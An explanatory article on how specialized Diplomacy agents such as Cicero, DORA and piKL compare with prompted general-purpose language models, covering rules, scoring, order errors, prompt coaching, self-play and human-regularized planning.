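# Prompted general-purpose language models and specialized agents such as Cicero in the game of Diplomacy

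## The game and the two kinds of player

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game by the American designer Allan B. Calhamer. Each player commands one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. The players move armies and fleets across a map, but they spend most of their time talking. Before every turn they meet in private to propose alliances, trade information, and threaten or mislead one another. The only element of chance is who gets which country. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used the game as a test for several decades because a good player has to both calculate and negotiate, whereas in chess, Go or poker there is nothing to gain from talking to an opponent.

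In December 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They built the program at Meta and trained it on records of human games. It was the first to play the full game, including negotiation, at a human level. Other researchers have since had general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, play Diplomacy. These models get written instructions and some supporting software, but no training for the game. Comparing them with Cicero is one way to study what specialized training adds once a general model can play from instructions alone.

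### The rules

The seven powers are England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Turkey. In the sixth edition of the rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 of the provinces are supply centers, and each center lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet. Every power starts with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. That leaves 12 centers unowned. A player who controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. Players call this a solo.

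Play begins in 1901, and each game year has a spring turn, a fall turn and a winter adjustment. In spring and fall the players first negotiate. In face-to-face games they have half an hour before the opening turn and 15 minutes before each later one. All seven players then secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders together. Centers change hands only after the fall turn, so an army that enters a center in spring and leaves in fall does not capture it. In winter a player with more centers than units may build new units in vacant home centers, and a player with fewer centers than units must disband the excess.

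There are four kinds of order. A unit can hold (stay where it is), move to a neighboring province, or support another unit, adding its strength to that unit's attack or defense instead of moving. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. All units are equally strong, and no two can share a province. Combat involves no dice; the larger force wins, and equal forces block each other.

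In one of the rulebook's examples, France has an army in Marseilles and Germany has one next door in Burgundy. France orders its army to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army to hold. The two armies are equally strong, so neither moves. If France also has an army in Gascony and orders it to support the move, the attack has a strength of 2 against 1. The army from Marseilles then enters Burgundy, and the German army has to retreat or disband.

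Germany can prepare for this by placing a second army in Munich, which also borders Burgundy, to support the first one where it stands. The forces are then 2 against 2, which is again a standoff. To break it, France needs a third army beside Burgundy. But France starts the game with only two armies and a fleet, and a fleet cannot act inland, so early on the third army has to come from another power, such as an English army in Belgium. The rules allow a unit to support another power's unit, and much of the negotiation in Diplomacy is about such support.

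England may promise the support, but France must write its orders before seeing England's, and the rules don't bind England to its promise, even a written one. If the English army holds in Belgium, the attack stalls at 2 against 2 and both French armies have wasted their turn. If it moves into Picardy instead, it stands next to Paris while the French armies are busy elsewhere. One of the rulebook's diagrams shows another broken promise. Russia tells Germany that a Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. The German army trying to enter Prussia has to stay in Berlin, where it blocks a German fleet that was ordered to take its place.

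Support can also fail without any bad faith. A support order counts only if it matches the move the other unit makes, so it fails if two allies misunderstand each other about that move. An attack on the supporting unit also usually cancels its support, even if the attack doesn't dislodge the unit. This is why good players tend to name units and provinces in their messages, and why a general promise of friendship is much less useful than an agreed set of orders.

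*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting tension between cooperation and betrayal. The seven powers are fairly even at the start, so a player needs allies to get ahead. But only one player can win, so the alliances eventually break, and a player who plans a betrayal has a strong reason to keep the victim's trust until orders are submitted.

Choosing orders is hard even without negotiation. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the average number of possible orders as 26 per unit. At that average, a player with three units has about 17,600 combinations to choose from, and a player with ten has more than 100 trillion. The other six players choose their orders at the same time, so no program can check every combination.

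### Play with and without messages

Diplomacy players call negotiation "press". In full-press Diplomacy, players may say anything to one another in private. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, they submit orders without exchanging messages. In public-press Diplomacy, which is rare, everyone reads every message. The 156,468 human games that Paquette and colleagues collected included 105,266 full-press, 33,279 no-press and 1,290 public-press games.

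Players who cannot send messages still communicate through their orders. They can offer an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit unasked, or declare war by massing units on a border. Where the software accepts impossible orders but ignores them, players can use those as signals too. Paquette and colleagues give the example of a Russian army in St. Petersburg that "supports" an English army in Paris moving to London. The order has no effect on the board, but France may read it as a suggestion to attack England. To propose a draw, a player can order a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

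Researchers can use the no-press game to study tactics and tacit cooperation without the added difficulty of language. Success there is evidence that a system can choose good orders, but not that it can converse well. A good result in full-press play is harder to interpret, because strong tactics can make up for weak negotiation.

### Scoring a game that nobody wins

Most games end without a solo. About 60% of the human games in the collection of Paquette and colleagues were draws, often because the other players had joined forces to stop a leader. Under the rulebook, the survivors can agree to share a draw equally. The players can also set a limit of turns or hours, after which whoever has the most centers wins. Tournaments and experiments need a finer measure of results, and which one they choose changes how people play.

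Under draw-size scoring, a solo takes all the points and a draw splits them equally among the players who are part of it. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on a Diplomacy player's blog, describes the side effects: players gang up on the weakest survivors to make the draw smaller, and they seldom risk a good draw by betraying an ally for a solo. Center-count systems look at the board instead. The simplest gives each survivor a share of the points in proportion to centers. Sum-of-squares scoring, which Meta's researchers used, squares the counts first. If player *i* ends with *C<sub>i</sub>* centers, that player's share is

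*C<sub>i</sub>*² / (*C*<sub>1</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *C*<sub>7</sub>²).

Suppose that three players survive, with 16, 10 and 8 centers:

| Centers at the end | Draw-size | Proportional | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.3% | 47.1% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 29.4% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 23.5% | 15.2% |

The leader has twice as many centers as the last player and gets four times the points. A later part of *Tournament Scoring* says that sum-of-squares leads to fewer ties and livelier games but exaggerates small gaps. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, after at most 16 rounds of movement orders, and used this formula to divide the points. The seven shares always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for any score of this type.

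Work on prompted models has used other measures. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. Its score for each power adds the last year in which the power was still alive (counted from 1900), the number of centers it held then and, if it won, a bonus point for each year left before the cut-off. A power that survives to a cut-off in 1925 with 12 centers scores 37, and 25 of those points are for staying alive. The players do not share a fixed total, so nobody can convert such a score into a sum-of-squares percentage or compare it with Cicero's.

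### Language models, training and self-play

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and current models have billions of them. Prompting means giving a trained model a text to respond to, such as instructions, a description of the board and the latest messages from other players. The prompt influences the answer but does not change the parameters.

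Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on examples from one task. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) prompted models with situations from human games and found that the models negotiated in a different style from people. They then fine-tuned the models on human Diplomacy messages, which brought their style closer to that of people.

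This kind of fine-tuning teaches by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward such as points or a win, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to it. The practice games come from self-play, in which copies of the same system fill every seat. A recent success is Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a two-player war game with hidden pieces. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it learned from 163 million games against itself and then beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to 1, with four draws.

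In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play algorithms are guaranteed in theory to approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, no opponent can beat on average. The guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. Copies of one program may settle on habits of cooperation that suit each other perfectly but make no sense to a person. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since programs that learned to talk only among themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. More computing power does not solve this problem, so the builders of the strongest Diplomacy programs have used records of human play.

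### Cicero and the prompted models

Cicero is a specialized agent, a system with models and algorithms built and trained for Diplomacy. Its dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters and began as a general model of internet text, which Meta's researchers fine-tuned on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. A separate planner estimates what each of the other players is likely to do and chooses Cicero's orders in response. The dialogue model uses the planned orders to guide its messages, and filters remove messages that look nonsensical or harmful to the plan. Meta's researchers also built Diplodocus, a specialized agent for the no-press game, which plans in a similar way but sends no messages.

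A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that plays from instructions and a text description of the board, without being trained on the game by the experimenters. It may well have seen the rules or strategy articles in its original training text. The same model writes the messages and chooses the orders. Software called a scaffold turns the board into text, keeps notes between turns and checks the answers. Duffy and colleagues' scaffold lists every legal move in the prompt. If the model's answer is late, garbled or contains an invalid order, the software asks again, and if that also fails, the unit holds. Models with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards but about nine times the size of Cicero's dialogue model, can finish a game for about a dollar. The wording of the instructions matters a good deal. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*,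 an account by the makers of the AI Diplomacy project, describes how the models were lost at first and how telling OpenAI's GPT-5 to play more aggressively turned it from an easy victim into a serious contender. A prompted model's results therefore depend on its prompt and scaffold as well as on the model itself.

Both kinds of player can be judged on three things. The first is tactical skill, which covers whether the player gives legal orders, coordinates its own units, and predicts what the other players will do.

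Another is honesty about intentions, which can fail in two ways. A lie misstates what the speaker plans when speaking. A broken promise is a commitment the speaker does not carry out, whether or not they planned to when they made it. Wongkamjan and colleagues imagine that Germany agrees with England to move a unit to Sweden, then sends it to Denmark because France has become a threat, without telling England. Germany has broken a promise but may not have lied. Orders are public, so an observer can count broken promises by comparing messages with moves, but identifying a lie also requires evidence of what the speaker was planning.

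The last is results, meaning wins, centers and scores, which depend on the opponents and the country played as well as on the player. In the human games studied by Paquette and colleagues, Turkey won 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%, and Austria lost nearly half of its games while France lost about a quarter. Cicero played against humans, whereas in Duffy and colleagues' main benchmark the model under test always plays France, one of the safer countries, against six copies of one small language model.

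## Issuing legal and useful orders

Even a good plan in Diplomacy fails if its orders don't work, and orders go wrong in four main ways. An invalid order is one that the rules engine (the software that checks and resolves orders) rejects, such as an army's move to a province it does not border. A failed order is legal but does not do what it was meant to, as when a move runs into an equally strong defender. A wasteful hold leaves a unit in place when it could have taken a center or helped an attack. A void support backs a move that no unit makes, so it changes nothing.

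Void supports are easy to write by accident. Suppose France has a third army, in Paris, during the earlier attack on a single German army in Burgundy. In the usual notation, "A MAR - BUR" moves the army in Marseilles to Burgundy, and "A GAS S A MAR - BUR" has the army in Gascony support that move. If France instead writes "A GAS S A PAR - BUR" and orders Paris to hold, the engine accepts the support because the army in Paris could have moved to Burgundy. But the support is void because Paris holds, so Marseilles attacks alone, 1 against 1, and Germany keeps Burgundy. If France had ordered Gascony to support a move into Munich, the engine would have rejected the order, because a unit can only support a move into a province it could enter itself.

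Invalid orders and void supports are nearly always mistakes, and software can count them. Failed moves and holds are harder to judge. A move that bounces off an equal force may still keep an enemy out of a province, and holding is the right order for a unit guarding a threatened center. A very timid player can also have a low error rate, since hold orders are always valid. Error rates therefore mean little without some measure of results.

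### Legal by construction

Specialized agents avoid invalid orders by design. The game engine can list every legal order for every unit. DipNet, the network that Paquette and colleagues trained in 2019 to imitate human players, assigns probabilities only to orders on that list. Cicero's planner likewise works only with legal orders. A prompted model writes its orders as text, and nothing in that process prevents it from ordering a unit to a province it cannot reach.

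Scaffolds usually list the legal orders in the prompt. This helps, but a model can still give an order that is not on the list. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess, includes cases where a model was given the legal moves and still chose an illegal one. Of 76 models, 54 had games that ended abnormally because of errors like this. Illegal moves made up 37.9% of the mistakes. In the other 62.1%, the software could not find an action in the model's answer, so a model can look worse at a game than it is because it fails to follow the answer format.

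Software can also restrict a language model to legal moves, as it does for DipNet. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) compares this restriction with free-text answers in a newly invented strategy game, using two small models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the models answered in free text, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and they won no games. When the software allowed only legal moves, the invalid ones disappeared. The restricted versions won 41 and 38 of their 50 games against the free-text versions, but mainly because the free-text versions rarely managed to act. The restricted versions lost most of their games against a player that chose legal moves at random, so although software can easily guarantee legal moves, this does not show that a model can play well.

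### Opponents that do nothing

In early 2025, many well-known models could not win at Diplomacy even against passive opponents. In *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each model played France against six powers that never moved or built anything, with no negotiation. The prompt listed all the legal orders, and a model that proposed an illegal one got up to ten more tries. Each model had 20 game years to win.

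France starts with three centers and can occupy the 12 neutral ones unopposed, for a total of 15. Each remaining center has a unit on it, and a single attacker cannot dislodge a unit that holds. To reach the 18 centers needed to win, France must therefore coordinate at least three successful supported attacks.

| Player | Centers at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 20 | won in 7 years |
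| Human | 20 | won in 8 years |
| o1 | 18 | won in 10 years |
| GPT-4o | 19 | won in 16 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | no win |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | no win |
| o3-mini | 13 | no win |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | no win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | no win |
| o1-mini | 8 | no win |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | no win |

Only three models won. Six finished with fewer than 15 centers, so they left undefended centers untaken for 20 years. The two fastest models, o1-preview and o1, were early "reasoning" models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini and o3-mini were also reasoning models, but they failed. Yao and colleagues report one result per model, so small differences in the table may be luck.

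The models were particularly weak at support orders. In games that two models played against each other without negotiation, GPT-4o issued 209 orders supporting its own attacks, and only 48 (23%) succeeded. For o1, 21 out of 46 succeeded. The models rarely supported another power's units, which is the basis of most alliances. GPT-4o tried this three times in the same setting and failed each time.

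Yao and colleagues also asked the models questions about the board, and the answers suggest a reason. Nearly all the models could identify where the units were and which provinces were adjacent. They did much worse when they had to combine such facts, for example to work out which territories France could attack and how many units each attack would need. A correct support order requires the same kind of combination, because the supporting unit must border the target, another unit must be moving there, and the two together must outnumber the defenders.

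The instructions also mattered. The prompt led the models through a long series of steps, including a reminder to check that the supported unit was making the attack. It also had them write out facts such as their own positions and possible targets before giving orders. With both, GPT-4o won in 16 years. Without the series of steps, it had 17 centers after 20 years. When Yao and colleagues also removed the request for facts, it had 15, the most that France can reach without dislodging anyone.

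These results are now mainly of historical interest. The more basic errors were already disappearing quickly among models of that period. In the benchmark's chess games, a model forfeited if it proposed ten illegal moves in a row. GPT-3.5-turbo lost about 86% of its games this way, while o1-preview never proposed an illegal move. When Duffy and colleagues released their work in August 2025, a model with only 24 billion parameters could win as France against opponents that did move.

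### Turning the board into text

A language model that gets only a list of units and provinces has to work out that an enemy fleet is two moves away, which a person looking at a Diplomacy map sees at once. Duffy and colleagues therefore wrote software that works out much of this information in advance and puts it in the prompt.

The software describes the board one territory at a time. The entry for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol gives the neighboring spaces (Armenia, the Black Sea and Rumania) and any units in them. It then gives the shortest routes to the nearest foreign units, such as the Turkish fleet in Ankara, two steps away through Armenia, and to the nearest centers that Russia does not own. The software calculates routes separately for armies and fleets, because an army cannot cross water without a convoy. Under each possible move, the entry lists the units that could support it,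 including foreign ones. An Austrian army in Budapest, for example, could support the fleet into Rumania. The rest of the prompt contains the positions of all units, recent orders and their outcomes, and the model's own notes and goals.

Even with this help, the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders in the main benchmark, depending on the model. The instructions in that benchmark were fairly simple. The errors may be partly because the list of possible orders covered moves and supports for the model's own units, but not supports for other powers' units, which the models had to work out from the map. Some orders also need extra detail, such as whether a fleet going to Spain is headed for the north or the south coast.

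At a rate of 10%, a power with ten units can expect one rejected order every turn. Most models also made more errors as their armies grew, because more units mean a longer prompt and more orders to coordinate, but OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro made almost no additional errors. A player needs 18 centers to win and will usually have a large army by then, so a model that writes good orders for four units and poor ones for 14 will tend to stall when it is ahead.

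Most orders were legal but passive. Many models, especially the smaller ones, held with more than half of their units. Supports and convoys were rare except among the strongest models, such as o3 and Grok 4. Orders to support a move succeeded only about half the time. The rest failed because an enemy attack cut the support or dislodged the supporting unit, or because the support was void.

### Persuading a model to attack

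Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models held so often because they had seen little writing on Diplomacy strategy in training. Whatever the cause, rewriting the instructions changed the behavior a great deal. The researchers tried three successively more aggressive versions on Mistral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters:

| Instructions | Main addition | Share of orders that were holds |
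|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | An order of priorities, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | The argument that holds waste turns and that even failed attacks tie down defenders | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | A claim that holding never wins, a demand to name the centers to capture, and more examples of supports | 24.1% |

The last version told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Moves then made up 66.1% of its orders.

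The fall in holds is weak evidence of better play by itself, since the model was instructed not to hold and could have obeyed by moving its units pointlessly. But moves also became more likely to succeed with each version, for all the models tested, and the success rate of Mistral-Small's supports rose by 18% with version 3, which suggests that the added moves were not pointless. Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model from the same company, also won more games as France, going from 3 of 10 with the baseline instructions to 9 of 10 with version 3, and it captured nearly twice as many centers. Ten games per version is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in 50.

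It is less clear how well instructions to attack constantly would work against better opponents. The opponents in these experiments were also mostly small models, which often order their units to hold, and constant attack works well against players who rarely counterattack. The same instructions might be reckless against people, who notice exposed borders and discuss them with each other.

The effect also varied by model. Aggressive instructions greatly changed how GPT-5 played, but according to Every, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the tested models without such instructions. So the choice of prompt can change which model performs best.

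### Replaying a single turn

Testing every change to a prompt with full games would be slow and expensive, and the effect of a small change would be hard to see because one early betrayal or lucky guess can decide the rest of the game. Duffy and colleagues instead use Critical State Analysis, in which they save the game at a chosen moment, change one thing in the prompt and rerun that single turn between 30 and 120 times. Since the position is the same every time, any consistent difference in the orders must come from the prompt. The method uses about one eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need, and 120 repetitions cost less than $10.

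They used it to look for ways to reduce bad orders, with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers because it made many errors. Three changes helped:

- **A second list of possible moves.** The full description of the board already contained the moves, spread across many entries. A short list at the end that repeated them raised the share of successful orders.
- **An explanation of supports with 12 worked examples.** This also raised the overall success rate, but most of the gain was in ordinary moves, and supports themselves hardly improved.
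- **Leaving out the orders from earlier turns.** The researchers had noticed that past orders influenced the models' new ones, even though the board had changed since. Without the history, the success rate clearly rose.

Combining all three changes worked best. At least two of them gave the model no new information about the position, since one repeated information already in the prompt and the other removed some. Some of the bad orders therefore seem to have come from the model missing relevant facts in a long prompt rather than from gaps in its knowledge of the rules. This is consistent with the rise in errors as armies grow.

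The result for supports is more discouraging. Examples can show a model how to write a support order, but the hard part is choosing two orders that fit each other and the board. The method also measures only whether orders succeed in one position, and an order can succeed without being useful. A change that helps in one turn may hurt over a whole game. For instance, old orders are some of the best evidence of how an opponent behaves, so a model that isn't shown them may write cleaner orders but interpret its neighbors' moves less accurately.

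### Does coaching count as specialized knowledge?

Duffy and colleagues present their software as a way for any language model to play without fine-tuning or specialized training. This is accurate, since nobody adjusted the models' parameters for Diplomacy, but the models still had help from people who knew the game. Those people had to recognize that holding was the main weakness and that supports needed explaining. The route finder is code written for the Diplomacy map. Even the simple instructions in the main benchmark included advice to expand aggressively and a warning that holds tend to waste orders. The researchers report that the basic set of prompts took months of testing.

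Refining a prompt is somewhat like training. The researchers changed the prompt, measured how the model played and kept the changes that helped. Fine-tuning does the same automatically with millions of parameters. A prompt refined this way contains knowledge about Diplomacy that helps the model, even though the model didn't work it out itself.

There is also a good case for treating a coached general-purpose model as different from a specialized agent. The coaching fits in a few pages that anyone can read and edit, whereas Cicero's dialogue model learned from the messages of more than 40,000 games. The coaching gives the kind of advice an experienced player might give a beginner, such as to use supports and to attack. It contains no openings, no judgment of particular positions and no guide to whom to trust, and the model still has to choose the actual orders. A person who had received this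 much advice would not be considered a trained specialist.

These models are probably best described as playing without specialized training but with some specialized knowledge. That knowledge matters for a comparison with Cicero because much of their performance depended on it. Without its detailed instructions, GPT-4o stopped winning against passive opponents, and Devstral-Small tripled its wins with better instructions. A benchmark can avoid this problem by giving models little more than the rules. *Age of LLM* (2026) does this in a two-player war game so that models have to discover strategies for themselves. This approach better measures what a model can do unaided, while a test with coaching better measures what a developer could get out of it.

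### Newer models

The models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark are more than a year old. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how newer models handle orders, although neither measures the share of invalid orders in Diplomacy.

*Age of LLM* covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 5,258 actions. Models still attempted illegal actions, and about 58% of these came from mistakes about the game state, such as where things were. Part of that game's map is hidden, so such mistakes should be less common in Diplomacy, where everyone sees the whole board. Models that attempted fewer illegal actions tended to win more, but the link was weak.

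The other study, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses Diplomacy itself. It gave models positions from human no-press games, along with the orders of all seven players, and asked them to predict the board after the turn. The models did not have to guess what other players would do, because the rules and the orders completely determine the result. In the spring and fall turns, when units move and fight, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted the whole board correctly 10.1% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 3.4%. A simple program that assumed every order would succeed, with a crude fix for two units entering the same province, was correct 4.8% of the time.

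These figures understate the models' ability because a single misplaced unit makes the whole prediction count as wrong. GPT-6 Sol reached 96.3% on a score that gives credit for each unit and includes the easier retreat and winter turns, although predicting that nothing would change scored 81.5%. Ni and colleagues also gave the models little time to reason and neither a map nor a list of legal orders, so a scaffold like Duffy and colleagues' would probably raise the scores. Giving GPT-6 Sol the three previous turns as well raised its result in the spring and fall turns from 10.1% to 18.8%. Leaving out the history helped Devstral-Small write orders, but it may be the wrong choice for a stronger model.

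Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders with different ones and looked at the cases in which the resulting board stayed the same. GPT-6 Sol, which was again given everyone's orders, wrongly predicted a different board in 83.3% of these cases, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 89.7%. A model that predicts an order will matter when it won't has little basis for avoiding void supports and hopeless attacks.

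Fine-tuning on game records reduces such errors, but testing orders in the rules engine is a simpler remedy. Specialized agents can run a set of orders through the engine to see the outcome. A scaffold could let a prompted model do the same before submitting its orders, and a void support would show up immediately. However, the player also has to enter orders for the other six powers, which the engine cannot supply.

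## How specialized agents plan around human opponents

Specialized agents estimate what each opponent will probably do, test candidate orders against those estimates, and pick the ones that lead to the best positions. The quality of the plan depends on how accurate the estimates are. Self-play alone does not produce good predictions of people, so Diplodocus and Cicero combine planning with a model of how humans tend to play.

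### Why self-play works for two players but not for seven

Self-play's guarantee in balanced two-player games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, rests on the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each sign a third of the time, and a player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent. In all such games, an opponent cannot profit by departing from the equilibrium, and the agent gains whatever the opponent loses. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how its opponent usually plays.

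In games with more than two players, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can hurt the agent as well as themselves, while a third player benefits. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, note that an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a good result in such games. In Diplomacy, two players can ally and both gain at the expense of the other five. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), players need such alliances even when they cannot send messages.

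Cooperation is also difficult because there are often several equally good ways to do it. Suppose France has an army in Marseilles, England has one in Belgium, and they want to drive a single German army out of Burgundy. Either army can take Burgundy, by 2 against 1, if the other supports it. If both attack or both give support, the German army stays where it is. Copies of one program that meet this situation thousands of times will settle on one of the two solutions and then cooperate perfectly. If one of these copies joins a game with people who favor the other solution, its orders will never match theirs, even though it plays as well as before.

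Self-play was enough for six-player poker, so the number of players does not fully explain why it is not enough for Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in their paper on Cicero that self-play may have worked in poker because the game offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### DORA, a program that learned only from itself

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained entirely through self-play, with no human games. The paper starts with a popular two-player version, in which France fights Austria on the usual map and the winner still needs 18 centers. Five leading players of this version, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA after practicing as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria. Its average score over both sides was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for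 luck.

The researchers then trained DORA for the seven-player no-press game and tested it against agents that had learned from human games. These included DipNet, the imitation network of Paquette and colleagues, and SearchBot, which adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games. They also built a "human-start" agent, which began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. In each test, one copy of one agent played against six copies of another, so a score of 14.3% would mean the two were equally good.

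| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among six SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot among six DORAs almost always got nothing. The last two rows compare two DORAs trained with the same algorithm, differing only in the random numbers used in training. Each did poorly among copies of the other. A difference in skill could explain one low score but not both, so each training run probably arrived at its own conventions.

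Starting from human play helped a lot, but the benefit faded with further self-play. The human-start agent's score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. This agent used the original human-trained network, which stayed fixed, to propose moves during its training games. When the researchers let self-play change that network too, the agent scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates, compared with 34.3% with the network fixed.

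SearchBot and DipNet only approximate people, but DORA later played 50 games against human players and had an average score of 13%. One expert, who reviewed some of those games without knowing which agent was playing, wrote that it seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do. For example, it repeatedly played Turkey as if Russia would not attack.

### Imitating human games

The obvious way to learn human conventions is imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning. A neural network takes the board and recent orders as input and assigns a probability to each possible action, meaning a complete set of orders for one player's units. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the actions people chose. For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues used about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy. They trained only on moves by the better-rated half of players and skipped turns on which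 a player had missed the deadline.

Networks trained in this way predict people well but play poorly. Paquette and colleagues reported that DipNet beat the popular rule-based programs of its time. However, a single DipNet scored 0.8% against six SearchBots, while a single SearchBot scored 49.4% against six DipNets. Both agents learned from human games, so most of the difference probably comes from SearchBot's search.

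Imitating human moves can miss the planning behind them, as an example from chess suggests. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of networks that imitate chess players of different strengths. The strongest network imitates players rated from 1900 to 1999 but appears to play clearly worse than they do, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. Strong players often choose a move by looking ahead. A network can learn which moves they usually choose, but in an unfamiliar position it has no calculation of its own to fall back on.

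Search without imitation produces strong moves that may not fit how people play. Jacob and colleagues therefore looked for a search method that finds good moves while staying close to human play.

### The formula behind human-regularized planning

Their algorithm, piKL, gives every player two aims. A player tries to get a high expected value, which in Diplomacy is the share of the points the player can expect from the resulting position. The player also tries to stay close to the anchor policy, which is the imitation network's prediction. If *τ*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the anchor policy, *u*(*a*) is the action's value and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the planner gives it, piKL looks for the policy *π* that maximizes

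Σ *π*(*a*) *u*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)).

The first sum is the expected value. The sum after *λ* (lambda) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the policy equals the anchor and grows as the policy puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. *λ* sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

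The solution follows from a simple condition. At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. The gain from adding a little probability to an action must therefore be the same for every action, which means that

*u*(*a*) − *λ* ln(*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)) = constant.

Solving for *π*(*a*) gives

*π*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*) / *λ*) / *Z*,

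where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts with its human probability, and the planner multiplies this by a factor that grows with the action's value. If one action is better than another by exactly *λ*, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

Suppose that a player has three actions. People choose A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, but their values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rarest action is the best. With *λ* = 0.1, the three products are 0.70 × *e*² = 5.17, 0.25 × *e*³ = 5.02 and 0.05 × *e*⁵ = 7.42. Dividing each by their sum, 17.61, gives the probabilities in the third row:

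| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor (human habits) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.240 |
| *λ* = 1 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.246 |
| *λ* = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.355 |
| *λ* = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

With a large *λ*, the policy reproduces human habits, and with a small one it nearly always selects the best action. An intermediate *λ* models a player who shares the usual habits but notices when another action is much better. At *λ* = 0.1, always choosing C has a value of 0.500 and a penalty of 0.300, for a total of 0.200. Copying the anchor carries no penalty and totals 0.240. The mixed policy in the table has a penalty of only 0.068 and totals 0.287, the highest of the three.

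In a real game, the value of an action changes with the orders of the other six players, so the planner works in rounds. It starts with up to 30 likely actions for each player, taken from the imitation network. In each round it draws one action for every player and uses a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It then updates the average value of each candidate action and applies the formula again. The predictions for all seven players gradually adjust to one another, and the average over all the rounds is the final policy. The planner searches only one turn ahead and relies on the second network's estimate for everything after that.

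### How well the compromise works

Jacob and colleagues compared different values of *λ* on 226 human no-press games held out of training. They also had each version play 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. With *λ* = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With *λ* = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without an anchor and was about 6% more accurate. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders correctly.

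The gain in strength came mostly from search. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL with *λ* = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, a similar search with no anchor averaged 31.3%, and the imitation network averaged 7.9%. The anchor mainly kept the search close to human play, without weakening it. However, these opponents were all programs, and several imitated people or used networks trained on human games.

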